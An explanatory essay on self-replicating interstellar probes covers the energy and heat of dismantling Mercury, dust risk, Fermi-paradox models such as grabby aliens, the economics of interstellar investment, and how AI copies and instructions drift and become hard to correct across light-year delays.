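Dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors is a compounding loop like the one described for solar panels on Earth. It starts with one square kilometre of panels on the planet's surface. The collectors deliver a third of the energy in the sunlight they catch, and a tenth of that is used to launch rock into space. Turning the rock into working collectors takes five years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be fully dismantled after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

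Their figures imply that a collector takes under three days to gather the energy used to make it, so the five-year processing time limits growth. The delay equation from the reinvestment model gives a doubling time of about eight months and a total of about 35 years, close to their result. The total is fairly insensitive to errors. If each collector took 100 times as much energy to make, the job would take about 125 years, and if processing took 20 years instead of five, about 110.

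Heat is a bigger problem. Nine-tenths of the energy goes into chemical processing and losses. If all of it turned into heat on Mercury during those last four years, the surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 kelvin to radiate it away, compared with about 5,800 kelvin for the Sun's surface. At a more manageable 1,000 kelvin, the planet would need over 100,000 years to shed the heat.

Builders could avoid much of this by processing the rock in orbit or by mining less of it. A thousandth of Mercury would make a swarm that catches a thousandth of the Sun's light. On the same assumptions, the heat from mining that much could escape in about 200 years, and the fusion launches would take 250 days instead of six hours. So the timetable for Mercury looks unrealistic, but the plan doesn't depend on it.

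The headline result depends more on the 30-gram replicator. An acorn grows in soil and air that other organisms have helped to prepare, and it doesn't have to make computer chips or starships. With the 500-ton replicator, the fusion launches take 11,400 years of the Sun's full output. That is short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years, but it would be a major project for a society.

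Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points. If w were a fifth lower, the fusion rocket would weigh 26 times as much. Their design also expels the rocket's own engine and tanks as exhaust until only the replicator is left, so the fusion engine would have to keep working as it shrank from hundreds of kilograms to almost nothing. A magnetic sail would avoid this problem if it worked at such speeds.

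As for dust, a probe at 99 percent of light speed that hits a grain of about a billionth of a gram absorbs as much energy as a grenade releases. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. That is for a cross-section of one square centimetre. With ten times as many dangerous grains, R would be over 700 trillion. At half the speed of light the grains matter much less, so faster travel is the part of the plan at risk. Drake (1985) discussed an earlier suggestion that centimetre-sized objects make interstellar flight deadly and noted that studies of meteors don't support it, at least for the inner solar system.

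### What an empty sky says about the arithmetic

Nobody has seen machines rearranging a galaxy or found an alien probe in the solar system. If expansion is as easy as these calculations suggest, that absence needs an explanation. Physicists call this puzzle the Fermi paradox.

Wiley shows how hard the puzzle becomes if civilisations are common. He multiplies the number of settled societies that have ever existed in the galaxy (100,000 to 10 billion), the share that send self-copying probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each sends (one to ten) and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). By this estimate, between 100 and 100 billion probes should be in the solar system now. But the number of societies is a guess based on other people's guesses, and the absence of probes is itself a reason to think it is much too high.

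Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that exponential expansion always fails. Human populations that grow exponentially tend to exhaust their resources and slow down or collapse, as may have happened on Easter Island. Other societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, live for long periods without expanding. Alien civilisations might have settled into slow growth and not reached us yet, or might have filled the galaxy and then collapsed without leaving traces we have noticed.

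Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that exponential growth can't last, and the formula R = 3u/g shows how soon distance ends it. They mention related work in which fast-growing civilisations collapse because their numbers outpace migration. But filling the galaxy doesn't require exponential growth. A frontier moving at a steady 1 percent of light speed, with a constant population at every star behind it, would cross the galaxy in 7.5 million years. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a slow-growing civilisation could explore with small probes. Their argument would also have to apply to every civilisation, since a single exception could fill the galaxy.

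*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and three co-authors, starts from cubic growth. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the places it settles and prevents new civilisations from arising there. The model has three inputs: how common grabby civilisations are, how fast they spread, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time, which depends on how many unlikely steps evolution has to get through.

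Hanson and his co-authors argue that humans have appeared so early, when many stars will last for trillions of years, because grabby civilisations will soon take the available space and prevent later ones from arising. They estimate the number of steps from Earth's history, and how common grabby civilisations are from the date humans appeared.

Seeing no expanding civilisations in the sky is much less surprising if they expand quickly, because we would have less time to see one before it arrived. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts expanding towards us. Its light takes a billion years to reach us. At half the speed of light, its frontier takes two billion years, so we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 percent of light speed, we could see it for only about 110 million years. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates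 that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that we would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

This rests on very little data. The date when humanity appeared is a single observation, and the argument about speed fails if settled regions look natural from a distance, as Armstrong and Sandberg think they easily could. Using the model as evidence that fast expansion is possible would also be circular, because the model assumes that some civilisations manage it.

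Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* describes another three-parameter model, by the astronomer David Kipping, in which probes spread between galaxies in an expanding universe. He reasons that if probes can cross the Milky Way in 20 million years or less, little stops them from going on to the next galaxy.

### Copies that are years apart

Copies in one data centre can exchange results in a fraction of a second. A message takes up to about six and a half minutes to cross a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A question and its answer take 20 years to travel between stars 10 light years apart. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second would produce more than 30 billion tokens while it waited for the answer.

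The long delays between stars break the reinvestment loop that drives growth on Earth. Suppose an investor pays for a ship that takes 100 years to arrive, and the settlement needs another 500 years before it can send back anything valuable. Only information is cheap to send, and it takes 10 more years to reach home. After those 610 years, matching a 1 percent annual return at home would take more than 400 dollars back for each dollar spent. Matching 5 percent would take more than 8 trillion dollars. Investors are therefore unlikely to fund expansion between stars for profit.

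Armstrong and Sandberg list other motives for expansion. Some groups may want to spread life for its own sake, and others may want to move beyond their government's reach. A dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere to stop such groups, or to get there before aliens do. A few committed people with enough energy could act on motives like these, so expansion is hard to rule out.

Software improvements also arrive late. A better model trained near the Sun and sent as a file at the speed of light reaches a settlement 1,000 light years away 1,000 years after its release. Until then, the settlement has to run old models or train its own, and its copies drift away from those at home. If engineers find a flaw five years after sending a file, the warning reaches every settlement five years after the file does, because both travel at the same speed.

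Correcting a ship in flight can also be slow. If its builders change their minds ten years after launch, their message takes about a year to reach a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed. It takes 990 years to reach one travelling at 99 percent of light speed, because that ship has a head start of 9.9 light years and the message gains only a hundredth of a light year on it each year.

Copying errors would cause some drift. Freitas's probes carry six copies of their instructions and resolve differences between them by a vote. He estimates that at a typical biological mutation rate, significant evolution would take about a million generations, or a billion years. If probes met and combined their instructions, as in sexual reproduction, it could take only 1,000 to 10,000 generations. Crossing the galaxy in 10-light-year hops takes about 7,500 generations, so in that case the probes at the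 far edge could be quite different from the original probes.

A colony's culture can drift even if its machines stay the same. In *Computer simulation of cultural drift*, random changes in each colony's customs make interstellar civilisations expand more slowly and into irregular shapes, and leave habitable planets near home unsettled.

Hanson has argued that expanding by many short hops would favour colonies that spread as fast as possible and use up resources as they go, because those colonies reach new stars first. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their plan leaves almost no generations for such selection to act on. One decision-maker could set the instructions before launch, and every settlement would be two or three copies away from the original. But the long distances that limit drift would also make a mistake in those instructions hard to correct. A probe bound for a galaxy a billion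 light years away would carry its original instructions for over a billion years, unless a correction reached it on the way.
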